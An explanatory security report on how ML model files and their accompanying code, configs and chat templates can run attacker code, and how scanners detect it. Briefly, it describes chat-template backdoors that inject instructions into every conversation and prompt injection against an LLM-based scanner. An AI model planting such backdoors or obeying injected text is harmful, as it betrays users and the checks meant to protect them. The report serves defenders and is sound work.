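| GGUF | A chat template | On use |
| Safetensors | Simple text metadata | Never |

**TorchScript** is a PyTorch format that lets a model run without Python. Its archive contains a folder of files that look like Python source and describe the computation, along with pickle files that hold the stored values. Despite its title, Palo Alto Networks' *TorchScript Model Arbitrary Code Execution Suspected at Model Load Time* says the suspicious code runs when someone executes the model. Code can run at either point. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists TorchScript among the formats that permit executable content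 during loading. It is sensible to treat a TorchScript file as a software package.

TensorFlow operators can read files and use the network when the graph runs, and Digregorio and colleagues describe arbitrary code execution in TensorFlow's SavedModel format as possible "by design". Kellas and colleagues had seen no real attacks that abused SavedModel or ONNX files, whereas almost all malicious models on Hugging Face used pickle. An attacker has little reason to use a more awkward format while so many people still load pickle files.

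**ONNX** (Open Neural Network Exchange) is a format for moving models between libraries. It represents a model as a graph of operators from a limited, predefined set, so a standard ONNX file contains no code of its own. Developers can define a custom operator when the standard set lacks one they need. The file then contains only the operator's name, and the user has to install a separate library that implements it. That library is ordinary compiled software and runs with the permissions of the process that loads it, so it warrants at least as much care as the model file.

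**Chat templates** are less obvious, because they come with language models whose weights are in an otherwise safe format. The template is a small program that combines the developer's instructions and the conversation into the single text the model reads. It typically loops through the messages and puts a marker before each one showing who wrote it.

GGUF, a format designed for running language models efficiently, stores the chat template as text in the file's metadata. According to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, the serving software automatically reads the template and applies it to incoming messages, and anyone with ordinary editing tools can change it without retraining the model. Someone who edits the template can therefore add instructions to the model's input in every conversation, even if the template never accesses anything else on the machine.

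How much else the template can reach depends on the software that interprets it. *Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical* (2026) compares several popular programs for serving models. vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and SGLang all pass the template to Jinja2, a general-purpose template library written in Python. llama.cpp has its own version, which supports only the features that model templates need. Ollama uses a different template language, and if a GGUF file has no template in that language, Ollama substitutes the closest match from a collection written by its developers. The template that runs can therefore vary between servers, even when the file is the same. Qin and colleagues class GGUF with the safer, data-based formats, which is fair for the weights, but a reviewer should still read the template.

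### What Safetensors leaves out

Safetensors avoids these problems by storing only tensors and optional plain-text metadata. A file contains no references to functions, and the loader does not have to create objects of whatever type the file's creator chooses. Kellas and colleagues note that loading a file requires very few kinds of operation, and that independent audits have supported the format's reputation for security.

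The trade-off is that a Safetensors file does not contain a complete model. Digregorio and colleagues call a format self-contained if a single loading command can restore the complete model from the file, and Safetensors does not meet that definition.

Some formats are both self-contained and free of code. XGBoost, a library that builds models out of decision trees, can save a model as JSON because all its models have essentially the same structure, which is already built into the library. Neural networks vary far more, so a new design often comes with separate Python files, which can run code on the user's machine even though the Safetensors file cannot.

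### How common pickle files are

Hugging Face released Safetensors, an alternative to pickle, in September 2022. Two studies of popular Hugging Face repositories, the folders in which authors publish their models, give very different impressions of how common pickle still is. Both counted a repository as popular if it had at least about 1,000 downloads a month.

| | Kellas and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
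|---|---|---|
| Repositories covered | All popular ones in March 2025 | Popular ones created between July 2025 and June 2026 |
| Number of repositories | 16,661 | 10,023 |
| Share containing pickle | 44.9% | 9.3% |
| How the researchers identified pickle | File extensions | Hugging Face's scan results, with further checks where these were missing |

The 44.9% and 9.3% figures cover different sets of repositories, so they don't show that pickle's share fell by that much in a year. The first covers popular repositories of any age, including many widely used models that predate Safetensors, while the second covers only new ones. Together they suggest that most new models use other formats, while the old pickle files remain online and in use.

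The difference in method probably explains little of the gap. File extensions don't reliably show whether a file uses pickle, because several formats can share an extension and a pickle may be inside an archive. Qin and colleagues began with 10,125 files whose extensions suggested pickle and found that 580 of them, about 6%, did not need pickle. If Kellas and colleagues overcounted to a similar degree, the correction would be small compared with the nearly fivefold difference.

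Neither study gives the share of all popular repositories that contain pickle files today. A rough estimate is 32%, or about 8,400 of the 26,700 repositories in the two samples combined, assuming that every repository in the first sample is still popular and has kept its files. The true figure could well be lower, since some older models will have lost their users, but it's unlikely to be close to 9.3%.

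People who use a repository that contains pickle may not load the pickle file, because many model authors also publish a Safetensors copy and keep the pickle file for older software. Kellas and colleagues counted 1.7 billion monthly downloads from repositories with both formats, and some of those users will have loaded only the safer copy. Repositories that offer only pickle are more worrying. They had over 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded repositories. The researchers put pickle-only repositories at 21% of the total, although the count of 4,553 they give elsewhere would make 27%.

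Some new models still use pickle. Qin and colleagues found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 recent repositories, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month. The researchers inspected 706 of the files by hand and found nothing malicious. A rule that rejected every pickle file would therefore mostly block harmless models.

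## Python code shipped alongside the weights

Model authors often publish Python files with their weights when a model's architecture, or basic design, is too new for the installed library. One such library is Hugging Face's Transformers, which people use to download and run language models and many other kinds. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, Transformers has a Python file for each architecture that defines the layers and their calculations.

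A settings file can record that a model has 40 layers of a familiar type, but it can't describe a calculation that the library's developers have never seen. Siddiq and colleagues mention new ways of encoding word positions, new attention mechanisms (ways for a model to relate each word to the others), preprocessing for specialised data and optimisations for particular hardware.

The need for custom code is often temporary. Siddiq and colleagues give the example of the repository for DeepSeek-R1, a language model from January 2025. Its files define a class (a template for a type of object) called `DeepseekV3Config`. The list of built-in architectures in Hugging Face's *Auto Classes* now includes a class of the same name, so users with a recent version of Transformers should no longer need DeepSeek's own files. It's worth checking for built-in support before agreeing to run anyone's code.

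### From the configuration file to running code

Hugging Face's *Customizing models* uses a modified ResNet, an image-recognition design, to show authors how to publish a custom model. The repository holds the weights, two Python files and a configuration file, `config.json`, with an entry like this:

```json
"auto_map": {
    "AutoConfig": "configuration_resnet.ResnetConfig",
    "AutoModel": "modeling_resnet.ResnetModel"
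}
```

Each value consists of a file name without its `.py` ending and the name of a class in that file. When an engineer loads the model, the library goes through the following steps, which come from the source code in Hugging Face's *dynamic_module_utils.py*, part of version 4 of Transformers:

1. The library finds the `auto_map` entry in the configuration.
2. It checks the custom code flag, `trust_remote_code`. If the flag is on, loading continues. If the flag is off and the library has no code of its own for the architecture, loading stops with an error. If the engineer has not set the flag, the library asks in the terminal whether to run the code, and gives up after 15 seconds without an answer.
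3. It downloads `modeling_resnet.py` and tries to import every outside package that the file uses. If a package is missing, it stops and prints a command for installing it.
4. It copies the file to a cache folder named after the commit, the saved version of the repository that the file came from. It also fetches any other files in the repository that the first one imports.
5. Python runs `modeling_resnet.py` from top to bottom, with the engineer's permissions.
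6. The library takes the class `ResnetModel` from the result and builds the model with it.

In step 5, Python runs every statement outside a function, even those unrelated to `ResnetModel`. A reviewer who reads only that class can therefore miss code that runs on loading. The functions inside the class run later, some when the library builds the model and others each time the model processes an input.

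The installation command in step 3 may also be unsafe. An engineer who runs it installs whatever packages the model's author named, and those packages contain their own code.

Hugging Face advises users to turn on the flag only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read. The flag has no intermediate setting, such as running the code without network access.

### Pinning to a revision

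By default, the library loads the newest version of a repository. If the author, or an attacker who has taken over the author's account, uploads new Python files, the engineer's unchanged script will run them the next time it loads the model. After fetching new code files, the version 4 loader prints a warning asking the user to check them for malicious additions, but it runs them immediately, so the warning is mostly useful for working out afterwards what happened.

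Hugging Face recommends pinning, which means loading a specific revision. The engineer copies the commit hash, a long identifier for one exact version of the files, into the loading command. The library also accepts a branch or tag name, but an author can later attach either name to different files.

Pinning gives the engineer the same files every time, which helps only if somebody has checked those files. It also leaves several gaps:

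- **Code in a second repository.** An `auto_map` entry can name a class in a different repository from the weights. In Hugging Face's loader, the model's pin does not carry over to that repository, and the newest code there will run unless the engineer also sets a separate option, `code_revision`.
- **Imported packages.** These come from the engineer's own installation, so their versions can change while the model's files stay the same.
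- **Further downloads.** Pinned code can itself fetch something unpinned. Siddiq and colleagues found 3,803 instances of unsafe downloads from Hugging Face in the custom code they analysed there.
- **The local cache.** An attacker who can alter files on the engineer's machine can change the code after it has arrived.

### When the flag fails

The flag protects users only if every part of a program that can load custom code enforces it. Developers of three popular libraries have recently overlooked some of those parts.

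vLLM, a program for serving language models, had three such flaws in quick succession. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-66448 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, versions before 0.11.1 could run a repository's code even when the user had explicitly set the flag to off. That code could come from a second repository, so the one the user had looked at might appear harmless. NVD's *CVE-2026-22807 Detail* describes a broader flaw, in which versions from 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.14.0 loaded `auto_map` code at server start-up without checking the flag. After both repairs, OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* reported that two of vLLM's model files had the flag permanently switched on, which overrode the user's refusal.

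Before version 0.38.0, Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating and similar models, checked the flag when it downloaded a model but not when it later loaded the model's code, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-44513 Detail*. A related entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-45804 Detail*, describes how the files could change between the check and the loading. Zaban and Shani (2026) showed in *FaceHugger* that an attacker could exploit such flaws to run code on any machine that loaded a malicious repository. Diffusers has about seven million downloads a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*.

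The third library was Transformers itself. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) reported in May that a setting in a model's configuration could make the library download and run an attacker's Python. INCIBE lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable. Pluto Security, which found the flaw, says in *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* that it affects only versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only when an optional package called `kernels` is installed. Its range is probably the accurate one, since its researchers identified the release that introduced the flaw. Users were exposed for about six months before the fix on 4 March 2026, and INCIBE published its entry 81 days later.

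The safest place for the check is immediately before the code runs, so that no loading path can bypass it. vLLM's documented loading function now checks the flag just before it fetches a class. However, a model file with the flag permanently on would still pass this check. Leaving the flag off is still worthwhile, but it isn't enough protection on its own for an engineer who loads strangers' models.

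### How many repositories contain custom code

Siddiq and colleagues looked for custom code on five model-sharing platforms. They counted a repository if it met any of these conditions:

- It had the tag `custom_code`.
- It contained a file named `tokenizer.py`, `__init__.py` or `hubconf.py`.
- It contained a Python file whose name began with `modeling_`, `tokenization_` or `configuration_`.

They included everything on OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library.

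| Platform | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

In total, 46,097 repositories contain custom code. Some are probably copies of one another, because OpenCSG's numbers jumped in 2024, around the time it introduced a feature for mirroring other sites.

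The figure of 1.74% may understate how common custom code is in practice, because the researchers did not weight repositories by downloads. An abandoned experiment counts as much as DeepSeek-R1. Hugging Face users created fewer than 100 repositories with custom code a month in late 2022 and 4,898 in April 2025. Siddiq and colleagues attribute the peaks to major releases, including DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Llama 4 and Qwen 3 that April, but their only evidence is the timing.

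Tags and file names are quick to check across two million repositories, but the results can be wrong. Many ordinary Python projects contain an `__init__.py`, so a repository can meet the second condition without containing any code the model needs. An author can also give a custom file any name, or keep it in another repository. For a single model, it is better to look for `auto_map` in `config.json` and the repository's other configuration files, because the library uses that entry to find the code.

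### Which files can run on loading

The repositories contained 128,487 Python files. Many were training scripts, utilities or leftovers that would never run when somebody loaded the model. Siddiq and colleagues excluded them with a reachability analysis, which identifies the code a program can reach from a given starting point.

The analysis started with the files that matched the naming conditions. A tool called JARVIS then followed imports from file to file to build a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. For example, if `modeling_resnet.py` uses a function in `layers.py` but neither uses `train.py`, the first two files stay in the analysis and `train.py` drops out. This left 67,009 files, or 52% of the total.

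JARVIS examines code without running it, so it can miss files whose names the program determines only at runtime. The researchers therefore call their results a lower bound on exposure. But a reachable file may never run, and the tools they used next raise many false alarms, so the number of real weaknesses could be well below their counts.

### What the code analysers found

The researchers ran four tools on the remaining files. Bandit and Semgrep look for risky patterns in source code. CodeQL turns a program into a database and can trace how data moves through it. YARA searches for text and byte sequences associated with known malware, in this case with 7,657 rules. The results for Hugging Face were:

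| Tool | Repositories with a match | Most common match | Share of that tool's matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 2,824 (7.70%) | Use of `assert` | 78% |
| YARA | 2,562 (6.98%) | Signature of a 3D drawing format | 83% |
| CodeQL | 1,894 (5.16%) | Possible timing attack on a secret | 98% |
| Semgrep | 1,691 (4.60%) | NumPy used inside PyTorch code | 42% |

An `assert` statement stops a program if a condition is false. Model authors often use one to check that an array has the right shape. Python can be configured to skip these statements, so programmers shouldn't use them to enforce security, but an `assert` on its own doesn't help an attacker.

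CodeQL's main warning is for code that compares a secret, such as a password, in a way that could reveal it through tiny differences in timing. Siddiq and colleagues take the 34,132 warnings on Hugging Face as a sign of weak security habits. A simpler explanation may be the word "token", which means a credential in security software and a piece of text in a language model. A tool that relies on variable names could easily misclassify `pad_token` as a secret. The same confusion might explain why Bandit reported 10,097 hard-coded passwords in code that has little reason to contain any.

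Most of YARA's matches were for a file format used in engineering, probably because some Python files happened to contain the same few bytes. The next most common were for two rules that look for virtual machine detection, with 1,260 matches each. Malware sometimes checks for a virtual machine so that it can hide its malicious behavior from analysts. But the two rules also matched equally often on ModelScope, at 164 each, so the same pieces of text may have triggered both. In their conclusion, Siddiq and colleagues describe such matches as most of the malicious code they found. In their results section, they are more careful and do not treat the matches as proof of malice, which seems right.

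Semgrep produced the most useful leads. It found 494 uses of `eval`, which runs text as Python, and 1,557 uses of pickle in PyTorch code. Even code written without malice could let an attacker run a program if the text or pickle comes from an untrusted source. A reviewer would still have to check where the data comes from in each case.

These results don't show how many of the repositories are malicious, because the tools mostly look for mistakes, and a program written to steal data may contain none. It could read private files and send them to a website with the same ordinary functions that legitimate programs use. Bandit's warnings are also a poor indicator of whether code deserves trust, since it flagged 12 of the 16 repositories on OpenMMLab, the only one of the five platforms where maintainers review every contribution.

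Siddiq and colleagues also tried ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit, and none of these scanners reported anything in the code that can run when a model is loaded. This result isn't reassuring, because the scanners mainly inspect serialized model files. An engineer learns very little about `modeling_resnet.py` from a clean scan of the model's weights.

Attackers have used similar Python files. Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, who found nine dataset-loading scripts that were attacking users.

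### What the platforms do, and what developers believe

Siddiq and colleagues compared the platforms' protections as of October 2025:

| Platform | Who can publish | Automatic malware scanning | Warning about custom code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Anyone | On every upload | Banners on the site |
| OpenCSG | Anyone, with optional moderation | None documented | None documented |
| ModelScope | Anyone | None documented | Only after download |
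| PyTorch Hub | Anyone | None documented | A prompt before loading |
| OpenMMLab | Contributors whose code passes maintainers' review | None documented | None documented |

No platform ran custom code in a full sandbox. Hugging Face had the most protections, but some are easy to misread. Its "verified" badge, for example, confirms an organisation's identity but involves no security audit. The sample code on a model's page carries no warning about `trust_remote_code=True`, so a user may copy the flag with the rest of the code and never see the prompt to approve running custom code.

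The researchers also read 612 discussions and code changes about the flag, mostly from GitHub. Many developers thought it only let the library read a model's metadata. Some confused it with pinning and believed choosing a revision also gave permission to run the code, or that giving permission also fixed the revision. Others assumed it worked the same way for every model and library. The first mistake is the most dangerous, because developers who make it have no reason to read the code before turning the flag on.

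Many developers understood the risk and wanted to avoid the flag. Some copied a model's files into their own projects or altered the library to get around it. This gave them a fixed copy they could inspect, but if they didn't inspect it, they were running the same code without the check. Others asked the library's maintainers to add the architecture to Transformers, which is a better solution if the maintainers review the code properly.

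These discussions can't show how common each belief is. People who post about the flag are often having trouble with it, and the two researchers who decided which posts were relevant agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

### Functions named in configuration files

A repository with no Python files can still cause code to run if its configuration names a function that is already on the user's machine. An earlier flaw in Keras showed this, and in January 2026 Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, reported the same problem in the libraries NeMo (NVIDIA), Uni2TS (Salesforce), and FlexTok (Apple and the Swiss university EPFL).

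All three used Hydra, a tool maintained by Meta that builds Python objects from written settings. This harmless configuration creates the date 3 July 2026:

```yaml
_target_: datetime.date
_args_: [2026, 7, 3]
```

Hydra imports whatever class or function `_target_` names and calls it with the arguments listed under it. The three libraries' developers wanted Hydra to create parts of a model, such as layers, and seem to have overlooked that it would also call any other function.

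Uni2TS and FlexTok load weights only from Safetensors files, so their users had good reason to think loading them was safe. FlexTok could also read its settings from a Safetensors file's text metadata. The Safetensors loader did not execute that text, but FlexTok then passed it to Hydra. The custom code flag does not prevent this, because the function belongs to software the user has already installed. A search for Python files or the `custom_code` tag would find nothing either.

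Unit 42 told the developers in April 2025, and all three libraries now have allowlists. NVIDIA's fix, in NeMo 2.3.2, checks the name in the configuration against a list of approved packages. It then imports the object and checks that it is of an expected class or comes from an expected module. Hydra's developers added a warning to the documentation and a denylist of dangerous functions. The denylist was not yet in a release in January 2026. Unit 42 found it easy to bypass, and Hydra's developers warn users in the documentation not to rely on it alone.

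As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no attacks that used these flaws. There were many possible targets, as Hugging Face had more than 700 models in NeMo's format, and the flaw in NeMo had apparently existed since at least 2020. Unit 42 also found more than 100 Python libraries in use by models on Hugging Face, and almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way. Many of those libraries may be safe, since using Hydra is only a problem if a library gives it settings from an untrusted source.

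Palo Alto Networks sells a scanner that, according to the company's *PAIT-EXDIR-101*, flags models whose YAML or JSON metadata contains Hydra targets with suspicious code. A reviewer can do a simpler check by hand by searching a model's configuration and metadata for `_target_` and reading the name after each one. These names should refer to layers and other model parts, not to functions that start programs or run text as code.

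## How scanners find executable code in model files

A scanner is a program that inspects a model file for executable or dangerous content, usually without loading it. An engineer can search a short configuration file by hand, but many pickle files are too long for that. Qin and colleagues traced how 1,051 pickle-based models would load and recorded an average of 2,995 steps per model. To handle files this long, most scanners check only the names of the functions a file imports. This is fast, but a function's name is often weak evidence of how the file will use that function.

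### The steps of a scan

Suppose an engineer downloads a PyTorch model, `model.pt`, whose author saved the training date along with the weights. A typical scan goes like this:

1. **Identify the format.** Palo Alto Networks' scanner, for example, examines a file's contents to work out its format and then chooses the checks for that format, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Security Rules*.
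2. **Find the pickle data.** PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* explains that a PyTorch file is normally a ZIP archive. Inside it, `data.pkl` holds the pickled object, while a separate folder holds the tensors' numbers. The scanner needs `data.pkl`, because the numbers contain no instructions.
3. **Read the opcodes without running them.** The scanner can read the names after a `GLOBAL` opcode straight from the file, but for `STACK_GLOBAL` it has to keep track of which pieces of text would be on the stack.
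4. **List the imports.** For `model.pt`, these are a few PyTorch functions that rebuild tensors, and `datetime.date`.
5. **Compare the imports with a list.** A denylist of dangerous functions would not include `datetime.date`, so the file would pass. An allowlist limited to PyTorch's own functions would not include it either, so the scanner would flag the file.
6. **Report the result.** PickleScan, an open-source scanner that Hugging Face uses, names the file inside the archive and the import it objects to. In the sample report on PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, that import is `eval`, and the summary counts one "infected" file.

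A list of imports isn't enough to justify the word "infected". PickleScan has found the name of a function that can run text as Python, but its report doesn't include the text.

PyTorch users can carry out most of these steps with one line:

```python
torch.serialization.get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint("model.pt")
```

The function returns every import that is not on PyTorch's allowlist, so here it would return `datetime.date`. "Unsafe" in the function's name therefore means only "not on the allowlist". PyTorch's developers warn that the result can be incomplete because some files build new types while they load.

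### Rules about ability and rules about malice

A scanner may report that a file can run code, or that the code is malicious. Palo Alto Networks separates these findings to some extent by sorting them into rules:

| Rule | What it detects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Load-time code execution | Code that runs as soon as a program loads the model | A pickle file with an embedded attack |
| Run-time code execution | Code that runs when somebody uses the model on an input | A Keras Lambda layer with an embedded attack |
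| Suspicious components | Parts that could run harmful code later | Any Keras Lambda layer |
| Known framework operators | Operators that the model's library does not define | A TensorFlow model with a custom operator |
| Approved file format | Formats that the firm has not approved | Any pickle file, under the default settings |

After a load-time finding, an engineer should not open the file outside a sandbox. A model with only a run-time finding may do nothing harmful until it receives an input.

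Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* describes a rule that checks only whether a model can run code. The scanner compares the names of the layers in a `.keras` file with Keras's standard layers and reports any other layer as code that will run when somebody uses the model. It can't judge that code, which is not in the file, so a harmless layer and a malicious one would produce the same finding. The finding is still useful because it tells a reviewer which code to obtain and read.

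Palo Alto Networks' rule for unknown operators either blocks or allows all of them, so a firm that trusts one custom operator cannot allow only that one.

Some model formats contain code by design, so the presence of code is not a warning sign. A llamafile, for example, packs a language model and the program that runs it into one executable file. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* says the company's scanner looks for code blocks that are not standard in llamafiles. The document also recommends using checksums or digital signatures to verify the parts that should be identical in every llamafile. This is a stronger test than a list of suspicious names, but it only works for those parts.

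Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, show how much a scanner's score depends on whether it is judged on finding files that can run code or only malicious ones. They built their own test files, including 65 groups of harmless ones, many of which used custom pickle code. The ModelAudit scanner flagged 60 of the 65 groups. The researchers counted these as false positives because the files did nothing malicious, but they accept that such warnings can be relevant to security. If a firm wants to know which files can run code, most of those 60 warnings may be correct.

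Public labels are often misleading. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded a Keras model to Hugging Face with a Lambda layer whose code did nothing. JFrog's scanner labelled it "Unsafe" and reported malicious code in the layer. Hugging Face shows the most severe label that any of its scanners gives, so users saw a harmless model marked "Unsafe". The researchers also uploaded malicious files in a format that none of the scanners supported, and Hugging Face labelled those "Safe" when "Not scanned" would have been accurate.

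### How accurate the common scanners are

Three open-source scanners use different kinds of list. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, uses a denylist. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, uses a short allowlist. The tool can also decompile a pickle file, which helps a reviewer read it, according to Trail of Bits' *Fickling*. PickleScan uses both kinds of list, and can flag functions that are on neither as well as those on its denylist.

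Qin and colleagues compared the three with DITTO, a scanner of their own, on 959 benign and 92 malicious models:

| Scanner | Models scanned | Benign models wrongly flagged | Malicious models wrongly passed | Malicious models caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 76 of 92 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 85 of 92 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 82 of 92 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 92 of 92 |

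The two error rates cover only the models that each scanner scanned. The counts on the right, which follow from the published rates, also include the models it could not scan. PickleScan passed no malicious model that it scanned, but it could not scan seven others. ModelScan passed seven malicious models and could not scan nine, so it failed to catch 17% of the malicious models. A firm that uses either scanner needs a policy for files it cannot scan, and the sensible one is to treat them as unsafe until somebody has looked at them.

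Lan and colleagues found an even larger gap. ModelScan reached a verdict on only 67 of the 135 groups of test files with a known answer, though all 67 verdicts were correct. It caught 22 of the 70 malicious groups and reached no verdict on the other 48. Fickling flagged all 48, but it also flagged every harmless group on which it reached a verdict, so this is poor evidence that it can tell an attack from an ordinary model.

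Fickling raises false alarms because, by default, it permits only a few basic imports, such as Python's `set` and `bool`, while most models also need functions from machine-learning libraries. Its figures reflect that default list, and a firm that maintains a longer one should get fewer false alarms.

Commercial services have gaps in coverage too. Microsoft's *AI model security* describes a preview service that scans registered models once a week and cannot scan files larger than 10 GB. The largest model in Qin and colleagues' benchmark was 31.7 GB. Developers can also start a scan when they build or release software, which avoids the wait for the weekly scan but presumably not the size limit.

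PickleScan's high rate of false alarms matters most in practice, because Hugging Face relies on this scanner. In a smaller test by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan flagged 177 (25.1%) of the 706 benign models they had inspected by hand. That rate is slightly inflated, since 21 of the models were included because Hugging Face had already labelled them "unsafe". Without those, PickleScan flagged 156 of 685, or 22.8%.

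Many of the false alarms come from functions that have both harmless and harmful uses. One is Python's `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name. Files for YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models, use it to rebuild the model. An attacker could also use it, so a scanner that checks only function names must either flag both uses or allow both.

### The 21 models labelled "unsafe"

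Qin and colleagues found Hugging Face scan results for 8,859 pickle files in popular, recent repositories. Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers read the opcodes of all 21 "unsafe" files and found no malicious behaviour. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr`. ModelScan and Fickling also wrongly flagged all 21.

The finding seems sound for these 21 files, but it doesn't mean users can ignore the label. The study covered only popular repositories, and malicious files may well disappear before they become popular. The sample is also so small that, even if it were random, the true share of malicious files among all "unsafe" ones could be as high as about 13%. The researchers did not inspect the 5,840 "safe" files by hand, so the study doesn't estimate how many attacks Hugging Face missed.

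A "caution" label is probably even less informative to users, since about a third of the files had one and few people will investigate a warning they see that often.

Fixed lists also miss real attacks. Researchers have repeatedly evaded them, and Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that a malicious test file the company uploaded to Hugging Face went undetected.

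### How DITTO examines what a function is used for

DITTO tries to tell harmful uses of a function from harmless ones by following what the file would do with it:

1. **Open the file with the usual library.** DITTO lets PyTorch, or whichever library the model is meant for, unpack the file. It takes over just before the library would run the pickle instructions, so it examines the same data that the library would have loaded.
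2. **Emulate the pickle machine.** DITTO carries out routine opcodes as normal. When an instruction would import or call a function that is not on PyTorch's allowlist, DITTO records a placeholder with the function's name, its arguments and the earlier steps they came from. The function itself never runs.
3. **Discard irrelevant steps.** DITTO keeps the placeholders and whatever they depend on. This reduces the average trace from 2,995 steps to 404.
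4. **Judge the purpose.** A language model reads the remaining steps, decides whether the file is likely benign or likely malicious, and gives its reasons.

In one YOLO model, DITTO found that `getattr` fetched a method from the part of the model that detects objects, which is a normal step in rebuilding the model. In a malicious file, it found that `eval` would run text as code. DITTO reduced that file's 258-step trace to the two steps that mattered, so a human reviewer could check the verdict quickly.

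DITTO caught all 92 malicious models in each of three runs, with an average of about seven false alarms among the 959 benign ones. The researchers found that in 13 of the 20 false alarms across all runs, the trace held too little information to show that the file was harmless. In the other seven, the language model described harmless behaviour but still called the file malicious. When DITTO did not discard irrelevant steps, false alarms rose from about seven to 50 and it could not finish analysing eight models.

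There are several reasons to expect worse results in ordinary use:

- **The choice of language model.** The main results come from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small and older model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. The researchers point out that these were demonstrations that did no real damage, such as printing a message, but a firm would still want to know about them. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO made no mistakes.
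- **Prompt injection.** The author of a malicious file controls some of the text that the language model reads. DITTO withstood one preliminary test with misleading text, but the researchers accept that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.
- **The choice of attacks.** The researchers built nine of the 92 malicious files to demonstrate gaps in existing scanners, and designed DITTO to close those gaps. Most of the others are attacks that earlier scanners had found on Hugging Face. Attacks that nobody has noticed yet are missing from the test.

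DITTO is also slower than PickleScan, taking about 4.2 seconds per model instead of 0.2. Scanning 10,000 models would take nearly 12 hours instead of about 35 minutes, a delay most firms could accept.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a firm scans 10,000 model files, of which 10 are malicious, and its scanner catches all 10. The scanner's precision is the share of its alarms that are real. If f is the false-positive rate, meaning the share of benign files that the scanner wrongly flags, then:

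precision = 10 / (10 + 9,990 × f)

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.1% (PickleScan on the 706 models) | 2,507 | 10 | 0.4% |
| 0.7% (DITTO) | 70 | 10 | 12.5% |

If a reviewer needs 15 minutes per alarm, the PickleScan alarms would take about 630 hours to review and the DITTO alarms 20. Few firms would spend 630 hours on this, and staff would more likely start dismissing alarms unread. The scanner would then protect nobody, even though it had flagged every attack.

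DITTO would still raise seven false alarms for each real one. Its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of its alarms to be real. But a precision of 12.5% is still useful, because reviewers would read 80 files instead of 10,000 to find 10 attacks.

This problem is often hard to see in benchmark results because benchmarks contain a high share of attacks. Almost 9% of the models in Qin and colleagues' benchmark are malicious, compared with 0.1% of this firm's files. The researchers report that DITTO's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of attacks caught, is 0.966 out of a maximum of 1. With the same error rates, its F1 score on the firm's files would be about 0.22.

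The figure of 10 in 10,000 is an assumption. None of the 706 inspected models contained an attack, which is consistent with any rate from zero to about 0.4%. If only one file in 10,000 were malicious, DITTO would raise about 70 false alarms for that attack.

A firm could combine the scanners by running PickleScan on every file and DITTO on whatever PickleScan flags or fails to scan. This would take about three and a half hours for 10,000 files. The time saved is probably too small to justify the risk that PickleScan misses an attack DITTO would have caught.

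### Loading a file to see what it does

A dynamic scanner loads the model and records how the computer behaves. ModelTracer, a research tool of this kind, tracks the functions a file calls and the requests it makes to the operating system. Kellas and colleagues tested it on 252 benign and 84 malicious models. It raised no false alarms but missed 40 of the malicious models (47.6%). ModelScan, which does not load the file, missed only nine.

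ModelTracer did badly because it compares what it observes with a short list of suspicious actions, and the list left out some kinds of harm. Better lists should help, since the basic idea of watching a file load isn't at fault. Dynamic scanning records the code's real effects, however the author packaged it.

A dynamic scanner must run an attack to detect it. Qin and colleagues left ModelTracer out of their comparison because they considered it unsafe to run on an ordinary machine. Such a tool needs a sandbox with no credentials or valuable files, and a flaw in the sandbox could let the attack succeed. A single run also shows only what the code did that time. If the operator loads the model but never gives it an input, the scanner will miss code that runs only when the model processes one.

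For these reasons, dynamic scanning seems better suited to investigating a few alarms than to screening every file. Qin and colleagues used it this way when they doubted one of the 84 models listed as malicious in Kellas and colleagues' collection. They read the model's instructions, ran it in a sandbox, and concluded that it was benign.

### Loaders that refuse unlisted functions

A restricted loader refuses anything outside an allowlist, so it works without a test for whether a file is malicious. PyTorch's default loader, the weights-only loader, permits the functions needed to rebuild tensors and a few simple types.

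The loader would reject `model.pt` because of the training date, and the error message would name `datetime.date`. The engineer could then add that name to the allowlist, which is reasonable for a type that only stores a date. The first option the message lists, however, is to turn the restriction off. The message warns that this can allow arbitrary code execution, but an engineer in a hurry may well choose it because it will probably work at once.

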